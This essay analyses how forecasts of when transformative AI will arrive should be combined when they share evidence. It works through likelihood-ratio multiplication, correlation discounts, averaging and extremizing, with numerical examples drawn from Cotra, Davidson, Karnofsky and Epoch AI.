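World output fell by about 3% in 2020 because of the pandemic, then grew by more than 6% in 2021 and by 3% to 4% a year from 2022 through 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund. It is less clear whether AI has begun to raise productivity. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) calls the evidence on AI's economic effects to date "mixed".

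Recent growth counts against Roodman's curve. With an explosion in 2047, his simplified model implies growth in 2026 of 1 ÷ (0.55 × 21), or almost 9%, about three times the rate of recent years. If we start from actual growth instead, the model puts the explosion 61 years away for as long as growth stays at 3%, so the predicted date gets a year later every year. Platt's law describes the same pattern in forecasters' predictions.

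Six more years of ordinary growth do not count much against Davidson's view. He gave more weight to the steady recent trend when predicting the near future, and relied more on the long history of acceleration when predicting later decades, so he would have expected growth to stay ordinary over those six years.

Growth is therefore a separate signal in the sense that its errors have not matched those of the AI forecasts, since the two have moved in opposite directions. But it can still contain very little information about when transformative AI will arrive. Suppose a reader thinks ordinary growth up to 2026 had a 95% probability if transformative AI will arrive by 2040, and a 99% probability if it will arrive later or never. The likelihood ratio is 0.96, so observing ordinary growth lowers a 50% probability of arrival by 2040 to 49%.

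The same figures would be more informative about an earlier date. If the reader expected transformative AI by 2028 and thought there was an even chance that growth would already have risen by 2026, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.5, and a probability of 50% would fall to 34%. Most forecasters expect the economic effects to come late and quickly, so flat growth does not yet help distinguish arrival in the 2030s from arrival in the 2050s. Growth data will become more useful if AI systems perform a large share of paid work in tests and productivity still doesn't rise. That would suggest either that AI is less capable in practice than in tests or that the bottlenecks Jones described are holding back the economy.

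### One set of measurements in several forecasts

Today's forecasts share an input that did not exist in 2020. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and uses their times to estimate the length of task an AI system can complete about half the time. This length has grown quickly, and forecasters have extrapolated the trend. That extrapolation is central to the timeline model behind AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. Alexander uses METR's results to judge which of Cotra's assumptions about long tasks have held up. Sarma and colleagues propose several-week software projects as a trigger for revising timelines, and these can also be placed on METR's scale of task length.

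If METR's tasks are tidier than real work, every forecast that extrapolates from them will be too early, and their agreement will not reveal the error. Alexander cautions that lengths on METR's graph do not translate perfectly into real life. A forecast from different data is a better check. The 2030 median from Davidson's corrected model partly provides one, because Crox changed the model's figures for computation and algorithms without needing METR's measurements. But Crox ran the model when many people already expected AGI around 2030, and people are unlikely to look for mistakes in a result they expected.

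Double counting can also happen inside a single model. The AI 2027 timeline model estimates when AI will become a "superhuman coder", better than the best human programmers. In the model, progress can accelerate because AI systems speed up AI research and, separately, because each doubling of task length may take less time than the one before. In an online exchange with the model's developers, a critic argued that they had justified both with one observation, METR's finding that task lengths were growing faster than before. If AI was already speeding up research, the critic argued, that alone might explain the faster growth, which then could not also be evidence for a second accelerating process. The critic added that Epoch AI's data showed research progress constant in absolute terms, and so slowing as a percentage. After rerunning parts of the code, the critic also concluded that the two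 accelerating terms almost entirely determined the headline date.

One of the authors replied that the two processes are distinct. Longer tasks might become progressively easier to master even if AI gave researchers no help, and a model that left out AI's help with research would omit a real effect. He conceded that more sensitivity tests would ideally have been run, but doubted that they would have changed the model's broad conclusions.

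Both processes could exist, as the author says, but that does not answer the objection about the evidence. Suppose that task lengths used to double every six months and now double every four, so progress is 1.5 times as fast. If help from AI accounts for a factor of 1.2, the other process accounts for a factor of only 1.25. A modeller who credits each process with the full 1.5 implies that progress is already 2.25 times as fast, with a doubling time of 2.7 months. Comparing the model's account of the recent past with METR's measurements would reveal this mistake, but comparing its forecast date with that of another forecast based on the same measurements would not.

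## Rules for combining forecasts that overlap

The same pair of forecasts can justify different combined probabilities, depending on whether the forecasters saw the same evidence. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and flips it, and it lands heads. Anyone who sees this should give a 2/3 probability that the coin has two heads. If two forecasters both report 2/3 because they watched the same flip, the combined probability is still 2/3. If they watched different flips of that coin, it is 4/5.

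The same set of forecasts can come from overlapping or separate evidence, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can always combine them correctly. Every rule for combining forecasts contains an assumption about how much they overlap, even if the person using it hasn't noticed.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Multiplying likelihood ratios is right when the evidence behind the forecasts is conditionally independent. But forecasters rarely publish likelihood ratios. They publish probabilities, which already include their priors.

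Suppose n forecasters started from the same prior odds, O₀, and their evidence took them to odds of O₁, O₂ and so on up to Oₙ. The first forecaster's likelihood ratio is then O₁ ÷ O₀, the second's is O₂ ÷ O₀, and so on. Multiplying the prior odds by all these ratios gives:

combined odds = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) ÷ O₀^(n − 1)

The arithmetic is often easier with *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds, because multiplication turns into addition. If L stands for log-odds:

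combined L = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ − (n − 1) × L₀

Each of the n forecasts contains a copy of the prior, so subtracting n − 1 copies leaves one. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, notes that this is exactly right under conditional independence.

Suppose two forecasters both started at 10% and separate evidence took each of them to 30%. Their odds rose from 0.11 to 0.43, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9 each. Applying both ratios to the prior gives odds of 1.65, or 62%, so the combined evidence makes the event more likely than not, although neither forecaster thought it was. Multiplying their final odds without removing the extra prior counts the prior twice and gives 0.43 × 0.43 = 0.18, or 16%, which is lower than either forecast even though both forecasters found evidence in favour. This mistake does no harm when the prior is 50%, because the prior odds are then 1, which may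 be why it is easy to miss.

If the forecasters started from different priors, we can divide each forecaster's final odds by their prior odds and apply the resulting ratios to whichever prior we accept.

When many forecasts are combined, a small disagreement about the prior can change the result a great deal. Four forecasts of 40% combine to 93% if the common prior was 20%, but to only 72% if it was 30%, because the formula divides by the prior odds three times.

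Applying the rule to forecasts of dates can also give contradictory results. Suppose two forecasters each give 50% by 2040 and 55% by 2060, and their common prior was 10% by 2040 and 30% by 2060. Applying the rule to each date separately gives 90% by 2040 and 78% by 2060, which is impossible. We can avoid this by dividing the future into periods that don't overlap: before 2040, 2040 to 2060, and later. For each period, we multiply the two forecasters' probabilities and divide by the prior probability, then rescale the results to add to 100%. This gives 89% by 2040 and 90% by 2060.

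The rule's most serious failure is that it has no term for dependence between forecasts. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* calls this an "essential shortcoming" of an early multiplicative rule by Morris. Forecasts can be dependent even when they use separate data. Neyman imagines a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Two forecasters each see a different flip land heads, and each gives a probability of 2/3 that tomorrow's flip will land heads. Multiplication gives 4/5, but the right answer is 3/4. Both flips are evidence about the coin's bias, which would still be uncertain even if tomorrow's result were known. One head would therefore still make another more likely, so the flips are not conditionally independent given tomorrow's result. The same thing can happen with forecasts of a technology if two separate bodies of evidence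 both bear on how hard it is to build.

### Discounting for correlation

To find out how much information forecasts with partly shared errors provide together, suppose n sources each estimate a date. Each estimate equals the true date plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance (average squared error) σ². Any two errors have correlation r, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they are identical.

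The variance of the average of the n estimates is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) ÷ n² = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

With m independent sources, the variance of the average would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of sources*, the number of independent sources that would be as informative as the correlated ones:

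effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Four sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 4 ÷ 2.5, or 1.6, independent sources. As the number of sources grows, the effective number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so no number of sources with a correlation of 0.5 is worth more than two independent ones.

| Correlation | 2 sources | 4 sources | 10 sources | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
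| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit exists because averaging cancels only the errors that differ between sources. If the errors have variance σ² and correlation r, we can think of each as the sum of a shared part with variance rσ² and an independent part with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging more sources shrinks the independent part but leaves the shared part unchanged. If each source has a typical error of 20 years, averaging four independent sources reduces it to 10 years. With a correlation of 0.5, four sources reduce it only to about 16 years, and even an unlimited number would reduce it only to about 14.

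In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), Clemen and Winkler found that these upper limits "tend to be remarkably low". They also derived a formula for how much one more correlated expert adds, which is the subject of *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991). For equally good sources with a correlation of 0.5, the second adds as much information as 1/3 of an independent source, the third 1/6 and the fourth 1/10.

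The same discount works for probabilities. Instead of adding up all the forecasters' movements away from the prior, we take the average movement and multiply it by the effective number:

combined L = L₀ + effective number × average of (Lᵢ − L₀)

This rule is exact if the forecasters' evidence is equally strong and its errors follow a normal distribution. Suppose four forecasters started at 20% and each ended at 50%, so each one's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the forecasters are independent, their combined evidence multiplies the prior odds of 0.25 by 4⁴, which gives a probability of 98%. If r is 0.5, it multiplies the odds by 4^1.6, or about 9.2, which gives 70%. If r is 1, it multiplies the odds by 4, and the probability stays at 50%.

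A single figure for r can be misleading when some pairs overlap much more than others. Suppose three of the four forecasts are copies of one another and the fourth is independent of them. Three of the six pairs have a correlation of 1 and three have a correlation of 0, so the average is 0.5 and the formula gives 1.6 sources. Someone who noticed the copying would keep only one of the copies and have two independent sources. The figure of 1.6 is right only if all four forecasts are given equal weight.

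The sources may also differ in accuracy. If their errors are independent, the most precise combination is an average that weights each estimate in proportion to 1 ÷ its variance (*inverse-variance weighting*). If one source has a typical error of 10 years and another has 20, the variances are 100 and 400 and the weights are 80% and 20%.

Correlation changes these weights. For two sources with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the best weight on the first is:

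w₁ = (σ₂² − rσ₁σ₂) ÷ (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The second source gets the remainder. Suppose the more accurate source says 2050 and the less accurate one says 2060.

| Correlation | Weight on 2050 | Weight on 2060 | Combined date | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 2052 | 8.9 years |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 2050 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 133% | −33% | about 2047 | 8.9 years |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second source adds nothing to the first, although it would be useful on its own. In general, this happens when r equals σ₁ ÷ σ₂. Above that point, its weight is negative and the combined date lies outside the range of the two estimates. The errors are then so closely linked that the worse source's error is mostly a larger version of the better source's error. If the worse source gives a later date than the better one, the better one is probably somewhat too late as well.

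The mathematics is correct, but applying it is risky. Someone who uses the weights for a correlation of 0.8 when the true correlation is 0.5 will have a typical error of 11.5 years, which is worse than ignoring the second source. Unless there is a long record from which to measure the correlation, it is safer not to let the second source's weight fall below zero.

### Averaging

Two doctors may read the same X-ray and disagree about whether a bone is broken. If one puts the probability of a break at 30% and the other at 60%, the sensible estimate lies somewhere between, because both are interpreting the same evidence. Averaging suits this situation, and there are two common ways to do it.

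One way to combine two forecasts is to average the probabilities, which gives 45% here. Another is to take the *geometric mean* of the odds, which is the square root of the product of the two odds. This is the same as averaging the log-odds, and it also gives about 45%. The methods diverge when a forecast is extreme. Suppose one engineer gives a dam a 20% chance of failing this year and another gives it one in a million. The average probability is 10%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only 0.05%.

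If one engineer used the wrong drawings and we can't tell which, the 10% is right, because there is an even chance that the dam really has a 20% risk and the other possibility adds almost nothing. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case, in which someone has forecasts of 1% and 10% and doesn't know which expert to trust. Averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%, while averaging the log-odds gives 3.2%. Averaging the log-odds makes more sense if each forecast is an imprecise reading of how strong the evidence is, since overestimates and underestimates then tend to cancel.

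Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that averaging probabilities is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way to reach the best-supported belief. For that purpose they favour geometric averaging when opinions rest on shared information, and multiplication when the information is private. Their objection seems too strict for the dam, where exactly one of two analyses is right, but it is a useful warning against averaging by default.

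Averaging discards information when the forecasters have separate evidence. Pettigrew and Weisberg give a simple example in *Geometric Pooling*. Two people start with the same prior about a coin's bias. One sees 70 heads in 100 flips, and the other sees 30 heads in a different 100 flips. Taking the geometric mean of their beliefs about the bias gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100 flips. Their combined evidence is 100 heads in 200 flips, which is the same proportion of heads but twice as much data.

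Averaging overlapping forecasts doesn't prevent double counting. If two forecasts of 20% come from the same spreadsheet and a separate forecast is 60%, the plain average is 33%. Treating the duplicates as one forecast gives 40%. Anyone combining forecasts should therefore average those with a common origin first, then count the result as one forecast.

### Pushing the average away from the prior

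Averaging forecasts understates the combined strength of separate evidence, so some forecasters make the average more extreme. This is called *extremizing*, and it is usually done by multiplying the average log-odds by a number greater than 1. For example, three forecasts of 70% have average odds of 2.33. Multiplying the log-odds by 2 squares the odds, giving 5.4, or a probability of 84%.

An average forecast is worth extremizing because, as Satopää and colleagues explain, it tends to be underconfident even when every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Each forecaster stays fairly close to the prior because they lack the others' information. The group has more information, so its forecast should move further from the prior. According to Neyman, combining extremizing with the geometric mean is among the best methods available,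 and a multiplier of 2 has worked well on real forecasts.

Extremizing should move a forecast away from the prior. It is often described as moving a forecast away from 50%, which is right only if the prior was 50%. The two forecasters who moved from 10% to 30% both found evidence in favour, but doubling their average log-odds gives 16%, which is closer to the prior than either forecast. Doubling the distance from the prior in log-odds gives 62%, the same answer as multiplying their likelihood ratios.

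Shared information weakens the case for extremizing. When forecasters all know the same things, combining their forecasts adds no information, so their average needs no adjustment. In the model of Satopää and colleagues, N forecasters have equal amounts of information and any two of them share a fraction λ of it. The typical extremizing multiplier is N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)λ), times a second factor that is never below 1 and depends on how much the group knows in total. The first factor has the same form as the effective number of sources, with λ in place of the correlation between errors. For four forecasters, it falls from 4 with no overlap to 1.6 when any two share half their information, and to 1 when they share all of it.

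*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that the average forecast of a team that works closely together needs little extremizing, while the average of forecasts from very different sources needs a lot. In the model of *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017), more shared information reduces the right amount of extremizing and widens the range of cases in which the combined forecast should be less extreme than the average. A multiplier that worked for hundreds of strangers in a forecasting tournament is therefore a poor guide for combining four reports by colleagues.

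To measure the overlap, Palley and Soll, in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, suggest asking forecasters for their own estimate and for their guess at the average of everyone else's. A simplified example shows why the second answer helps. Suppose a large group is estimating a quantity whose true value is 60. They have all read a report with an estimate of 40, and each person also has private information that is right on average. If everyone gives the two equal weight, their estimates average 50.

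When they guess what the others will say, they know the others have read the report too, and their best guess about the others' private information is their own estimate. Their guesses therefore average 45, halfway between the report's 40 and their own average estimate of 50. Because 45 is below 50, we can tell that the report is pulling the group down. To recover the true value of 60, we divide the gap of 5 by the weight on private information, one half, and add the result to 50. If we don't know the weight, we can add the gap once to get 55, which is still closer to the true value than 50. The method needs a fairly large group whose members understand what information they have in common, so it suits surveys better than a handful of reports.

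### Modelling the shared premise

If two forecasts overlap because both rely on one uncertain premise, and we can say what it is, we don't need to guess a correlation. We can work out the combined forecast on the assumption that the premise is true, do the same on the assumption that it is false, and weight the results by how probable the premise is:

P(event) = P(premise) × P(event if premise true) + P(no premise) × P(event if premise false)

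Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance of AGI by some date, and both assume the human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. One calculates when developers will be able to afford to train a system of that size. The other compares past AI systems with animals of various brain sizes and extrapolates to humans. Their evidence is otherwise separate, and both start from a prior of 20%. We ask each to repeat the calculation assuming the brain does a hundred times as much computation.

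| | Brain does 10^15 FLOP per second | Brain does 10^17 FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 60% | 30% |
| Second forecast | 50% | 20% |
| Both combined | 86% | 30% |

Within each column the forecasts are conditionally independent, so we can multiply their odds and divide by the prior odds, which would otherwise be counted twice. In the first column the odds are 1.5 × 1 ÷ 0.25 = 6, or 86%. In the second they are 0.43 × 0.25 ÷ 0.25 = 0.43, or 30%, because the second forecaster's evidence no longer changes the prior. If we give the lower figure for the brain a 60% probability, the combined forecast is 0.6 × 86% + 0.4 × 30%, or about 63%.

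Ignoring the uncertainty about the brain would have given 86%. A subtler mistake is to allow for that uncertainty in each forecast separately. The first forecast becomes 48% and the second 38%, and multiplying them as if they were independent gives 69%. This is closer to 63% but still too high, because it treats one possible error in the brain figure as two separate risks that are unlikely to occur together.

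The answer also depends on the probability assigned to the lower figure. If new research cut that probability from 60% to 30%, the answer would fall from 63% to 47%. If further forecasts all supported AGI if the lower figure is correct but were uninformative if the higher one is, even an unlimited number of them could raise the answer only to 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 30%, or 72%.

We must weight the premise by its probability after we have seen the forecasts. If both forecasters would have reported similar results whether or not the figure for the brain was right, their agreement is no evidence for it. But if a wrong figure would probably have made their results clash, their agreement is evidence for the figure, and we should raise its weight.

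This method takes more work than the others and needs forecasts that we can recalculate. If a published probability is already an average over several values of the premise, weighting it again would discount it twice. A premise can also be false in very different ways, so it is often better to use three or four values than two. The number of cases grows quickly, since three true-or-false premises produce eight combinations. It therefore makes sense to model the one or two premises that change the answer most and use a correlation for the remaining overlap.

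### Choosing a rule

| What the forecasts have in common | Rule |
|---|---|
| Only a prior | Multiply the likelihood ratios and count the prior once |
| Errors from many sources that are hard to separate | Discount for correlation |
| The same evidence, interpreted differently | Average |
| An uncertain premise that we can identify | Combine the forecasts under each version of the premise, then weight the results |

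Real collections of forecasts usually need more than one of these rules. Suppose four forecasters all start at 20%. Three interpret the same dataset and reach 40%, 50% and 60%, while the fourth uses separate evidence and reaches 50%. Averaging the first three gives 50%, and applying both that average's likelihood ratio and the fourth forecaster's to the 20% prior gives 80%. Treating all four as independent would give 98%.

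A prior needs different treatment from a rival forecast. If someone starts at 10% and then finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, they should update to 50%. Averaging the 10% and the 50% gives 30%, and averaging their log-odds gives 25%, which amounts to using a likelihood ratio of 3 instead of 9. The 50% already includes the prior, so averaging counts the prior twice and underweights the evidence. Averaging two rival priors is reasonable when we can't choose between them, but we should do it before updating on the evidence.

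Often the correlation can only be guessed, because a single event that has not happened yet provides no past errors from which to calculate it. We can base the guess on where each forecast's uncertainty comes from. Suppose a shared projection of hardware prices contributes a typical error of 12 years to each of two forecasts, and everything else contributes a separate error of 16 years to each. The variances are then 144 and 256. The shared part is 144 out of 400, so the correlation r is 0.36, and the two forecasts are worth about 1.5 independent ones. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that people who estimate a correlation in several different ways can do better by averaging the results.

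A range of values is then worth trying, because the combined forecast can be "quite sensitive" to how dependent the forecasts are. For the four forecasters who moved from 20% to 50%, a correlation of 0.2 gives 89%, 0.5 gives 70% and 0.8 gives 56%. If the same decision is right across the whole range, we don't need to choose a correlation. If we need one number and find the three correlations equally plausible, we can average the three answers, which gives 72%.

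Someone who doesn't know how correlated their sources are may do best to use only one. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) gives the example of a treatment worth 30 to a patient with Covid and −20 to a patient with flu, where the two diseases are equally likely. Doctors know how often each disease causes a cough and how often it causes a fever, but not how often the symptoms occur together. Treating everyone with a cough yields 8.5 per patient on average, and treating according to fever alone yields 6.5. Without knowing how the symptoms are correlated, doctors can't guarantee an average above 8.5 with any rule that uses both.

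The result holds for any choice between two actions when there are two possible states of the world. With more actions, it can be better to use different sources for different parts of the decision. The result also concerns the worst case, so it suits people who know nothing about how their sources overlap. Someone who has traced the inputs of two forecasts and found that they share one out of five knows much more, and would waste information by ignoring either forecast.

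## The four forecasts combined, with numbers

We combine the forecasts for 2100 in Karnofsky's table to show how much the result depends on assuming they are independent. As a historical exercise, we take the 2021 figures at face value, including Cotra's mistaken forecast about algorithms, and ignore differences between the events being forecast, so that only the assumed overlap changes.

### A worked combination for 2100

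Three of the four forecasts give a probability for 2100: 20% from semi-informative priors, 70% from the survey of AI researchers and 80% from biological anchors. Davidson offered his 20% as a starting point for someone who had not yet considered what AI researchers expect or how AI works. We can therefore use it as the prior and treat the survey and biological anchors as updates.

The three probabilities are odds of 0.25, 2.33 and 4. Dividing by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratios:

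survey: 2.33 ÷ 0.25 = 9.33

biological anchors: 4 ÷ 0.25 = 16

If the two forecasts are conditionally independent, we multiply:

0.25 × 9.33 × 16 = 37.3

Odds of 37.3 are a probability of 97%.

At the opposite extreme, we assume the researchers and Cotra interpreted exactly the same evidence, so we average their likelihood ratios. The geometric mean is √(9.33 × 16), or 12.2. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 0.25 gives odds of 3.1, or a probability of 75%.

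If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the two forecasts are worth 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33, independent ones. We raise the average likelihood ratio to that power:

0.25 × 12.2^1.33 = 7.0

The result is 88%. It is approximate, because the rule assumes that both forecasts are equally strong evidence.

The chance that transformative AI does not arrive by 2100 is about 3% if the forecasts are independent, 12% with a correlation of 0.5, and 25% if they overlap completely. Complete overlap therefore makes that outcome roughly eight times as likely as independence does.

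Averaging all three figures gives about 57%, whether we average the probabilities or take the geometric mean of the odds. This is lower than both the survey and biological anchors figures because it treats the prior as a third opinion. It counts the two forecasts together as two thirds of one source, but they should count as at least one source at any correlation between 0 and 1. Someone might defend 57% by giving a one-in-three chance that detailed forecasts of AI are worthless, in which case we should stay at the prior of 20%, and a two-in-three chance that 75% is right. That is a reasonable opinion about reliability, but it would be clearer to state it explicitly.

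The weakest step in the calculation is the assumption that the forecasts share a starting point. The researchers answered in 2016, years before Davidson's report, and Cotra's model produces dates without starting from his prior. We inferred the likelihood ratios by asking how strong the evidence would have to be to move someone from 20% to 70% or 80%. Reaching the same forecasts from a lower starting point takes stronger evidence, so assuming a lower starting point oddly raises the combined result. The independent result rises to 99% if everyone started at 5%, the low end of Davidson's range, and falls to 95% if they started at 35%, the high end.

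A reader with a prior of 5% would end at 60%, assuming a correlation of 0.5. The strength of the evidence doesn't depend on the prior, so they would apply the same combined likelihood ratio of 28 that took us from 20% to 88%.

A likelihood ratio of 16 is also generous for Cotra's report, and 9.33 is similarly generous for the survey because its result depends so heavily on how a question is worded.

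### Karnofsky's two thirds

Karnofsky's own figure for 2100 is about two thirds. Moving from 20% (odds of 0.25) to two thirds (odds of 2) takes a likelihood ratio of 8, which is less than we gave the survey alone. Multiplying the likelihood ratios as if the forecasts were independent would have given him about 97%, so his figure does not show naive double counting. It is also below the 75% for complete overlap, although he thought his event was no more demanding than those in the other forecasts.

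He states no weights, so we can't tell how he reached two thirds. Giving Cotra's forecast a weight of 78% and Davidson's 22% produces that figure. So does lowering the survey's figure to 50%, to allow for the much later dates that researchers gave for the automation of every occupation, and then assuming that the forecasts overlap completely. Or he may have started from Cotra's 80% and lowered it for the burden of proof, as he did for 2060. Some double counting could even be hidden in his figure, if he gave the evidence too much credit and then made a large deduction for general scepticism.

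Davidson used the same three sources to estimate how likely a virtual worker is by 2080, and he published his weights. He gave Cotra's framework 70%, and the survey and his semi-informative prior 15% each. The probabilities he took from them were 50%, 45% and 15%, respectively, so the weighted average is 35% + 6.75% + 2.25%, or 44%.

The 50% is his own estimate using Cotra's framework; her best guess was 70%. The 45% is midway between the survey's results under its two question wordings, about 30% and 60%. Because he shows these figures, we can see that his disagreement with Cotra had a large effect. With her 70%, the answer would have been 58%.

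Davidson also averaged his prior with the forecasts that should update it. Updating the prior on the other two forecasts instead gives 47% if they overlap completely and 61% if they have a correlation of 0.5. Both he and Karnofsky therefore gave less credit for separate evidence than the update rule implies, though we might have suspected them of giving too much.

### The red-team exercise of 2022

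In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Simon and Vasco tested whether Karnofsky's probabilities follow from his sources. They left out the long-run growth evidence and used the three reports that give numerical forecasts of AI. They fitted a curve to each report's probabilities for 2036 and 2100, then combined the curves in several ways.

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
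| Survey | 25% | 41% | 69% |
| Biological anchors | 18% | 40% | 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 11% | 18% |
| Inverse-variance combination | 8% | 27% | 77% |
| Weighted average of the curves | 19% | 39% | 74% |
| Karnofsky | over 10% | 50% | 67% |

The inverse-variance combination assumes that the reports are independent measurements of the same date. The published percentages imply typical errors of about 36 years for biological anchors, 55 for the survey and 131 for semi-informative priors. The formula combines them into a single curve with a typical error of 30 years, smaller than that of any one report. It would shrink the error even if someone entered the same report twice, so two copies of the biological anchors forecast would appear to have a typical error of 26 years instead of 36.

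This false precision distorts the figure for 2036. The survey and biological anchors give 25% and 18%, but the combination gives only 8%, because a narrow curve centred on the late 2070s leaves little probability for early dates.

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 and we keep the same weights, the typical error rises by a factor of about 1.3, from 30 years to 39. (The factor would be about 1.4 if all three reports were equally precise.) The combined probabilities become 14%, 32% and 71%, and the combined forecast is slightly less precise than biological anchors alone.

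The weighted average does not have this problem, because an average of curves is no narrower than the narrowest one. But Simon and Vasco again used the width of each curve to set the weights: 65% for biological anchors, 30% for the survey and 5% for semi-informative priors. A forecast can be narrow because its author knows a lot or is overconfident, and it gets more weight in either case. Simon and Vasco also didn't adjust the weights for the inputs that Davidson took from Cotra.

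Another combination used curves of a different shape and kept only the range of dates that all three reports allowed. This gave 18%, 41% and 80%, exactly the same as biological anchors alone, so the other two reports had no effect on the result.

A separate fault in the curves explains most of the gap between their average of 39% for 2060 and Karnofsky's 50%. The published percentages match curves fitted to the calendar year rather than to the number of years after 2021. Such curves extend into the past, and the survey's curve implies about a 17% chance that the AI it describes had arrived before 2022. If we fit the same kind of curve to the years after 2021, the survey gives 50% by 2060 and biological anchors gives 54%, which raises the weighted average from 39% to 51%.

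Simon and Vasco concluded that Karnofsky's forecasts were reasonable, and recommended that he state the weight he gave to each source. Their test was not very demanding for 2100, because their results ranged from 18% to 80%. Without the curves that use only Davidson's prior, the range is 69% to 80%, and Karnofsky's figure falls just below it.

### Epoch AI's review of 2023

Epoch AI reviewed a wider set of forecasts in 2023. It separated the results of explicit models from the overall judgments of people and groups, and asked eight staff members how much they trusted each forecast. The table shows the average weights.

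| Forecast | Kind | Weight | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Model | 0.50 | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | Model | 0.28 | 20% |
| Phase transitions in economic growth | Model | 0.16 | 21% |
| Count of the insights needed for AI | Model | 0.03 | 15% |
| Computer emulation of the brain | Model | 0.03 | 88% |
| Samotsvety, a team of skilled forecasters | Judgment | 0.40 | 89% |
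| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | Judgment | 0.23 | 83% |
| Cotra's personal forecast of 2022 | Judgment | 0.17 | 97% |
| Karnofsky | Judgment | 0.12 | 67% |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | Judgment | 0.08 | 74% |

For the models, Epoch AI treated each weight as the probability that a model's assumptions are right and took a weighted average of the models' probabilities, which gave 54% by 2100. The figures in the table give 51%, probably because Epoch AI averaged smooth curves fitted to each forecast. For the judgments, it took a weighted geometric mean of the odds and got 88%. It did not combine the two results.

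Epoch AI based the weights on trust and did not correct them for overlap between forecasts. Cotra's work appears in both lists, and her personal forecast still uses the biological anchors model. Karnofsky also relied heavily on that model, so at least 29% of the weight on judgments goes to forecasts that depend on it. Samotsvety and Metaculus also overlap, because Samotsvety chose its members partly for their success on Metaculus.

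This had little effect on the combined judgment for 2100. If we remove Cotra and Karnofsky and rescale the remaining weights, the result falls only from 88% to 86%. A duplicate forecast gives one view too much weight in an average, but it cannot push the average above the highest forecast, whereas it can push the result above that if we multiply likelihood ratios instead.

Keeping the lists separate also prevented the worse mistake of taking the models' 54% as a prior and the judgments' 88% as new evidence. Epoch AI notes that the people making judgments may already have used the models, so combining the figures that way would count biological anchors repeatedly.

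Averaging the models is harder to justify. It makes sense if exactly one set of assumptions is true, but a prior and a detailed forecast can both be sound because they use different amounts of information. Brain emulation is also a separate route to transformative technology, so its success would not make the other models wrong.

The weights staff gave the models mattered more than any of this. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.14 and another 0.83. Using the table's percentages, their individual weights produce a 33% and a 69% probability of transformative AI by 2100, a difference the average doesn't show.

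### Adding growth

Epoch AI left out Roodman's model because it doesn't explicitly forecast AI. Growth evidence affects Epoch AI's average only through the model in *Phase transitions and AGI*, which builds on work by the economist Robin Hanson. The model counts how many times the economy doubled between past shifts to faster growth, and estimates how many doublings will pass before the next. Using it to forecast AI also requires judging whether AI will cause that shift. With the table's figures, removing this model would raise the average from about 51% to 57%. Growth evidence therefore lowered Epoch AI's average, whereas Karnofsky's email had listed growth among the reasons to expect transformative AI this century.

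In our own combination, the effect depends on how we use the growth record. The table starts from the 88% we get with a correlation of 0.5.

| Use of the growth record | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Roodman's projection as an independent forecast of AI | over 99% |
| A 10% chance that the old trend resumes because of AI | at most 89% |
| A growth-based prior of 21% in place of Davidson's 20% | 87% |
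| A reason to raise a sceptical prior from 5% to 10% | from 60% to 76% |
| A reason to lower economic doubt from 50% to 20% | from 44% to 70% |

Neither Roodman's growth model nor Davidson's modified version can predict when AI will restart the acceleration, so it would be a mistake to count either as an independent forecast of AI. According to Davidson, Roodman's model gives a 90% probability of explosive growth by 2063. If we treated this as a forecast of AI that also started from 20%, its likelihood ratio would be 36 (odds of 9 divided by starting odds of 0.25). Davidson's version, which starts from actual growth and gives more weight to recent data, puts explosive growth at 50% by 2093. Using that figure instead would still raise our result to 97%.

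A 10% chance that the old trend resumes because of AI is more reasonable but adds little, since the total is at most 10% + 90% × 88%, or 89%.

As a prior, the growth record matters only to someone who would otherwise start much lower. The phase-transition model's 21% is almost the same as Davidson's 20%, so replacing one with the other makes no important difference. In the discussion of *Phase transitions and AGI*, one participant calls the growth record "a relatively weak reason" to expect transformative growth within about a hundred years. But it could still persuade a very sceptical reader to start at 10% instead of 5%, and the same evidence about AI would then raise their estimate to 76% instead of 60%.

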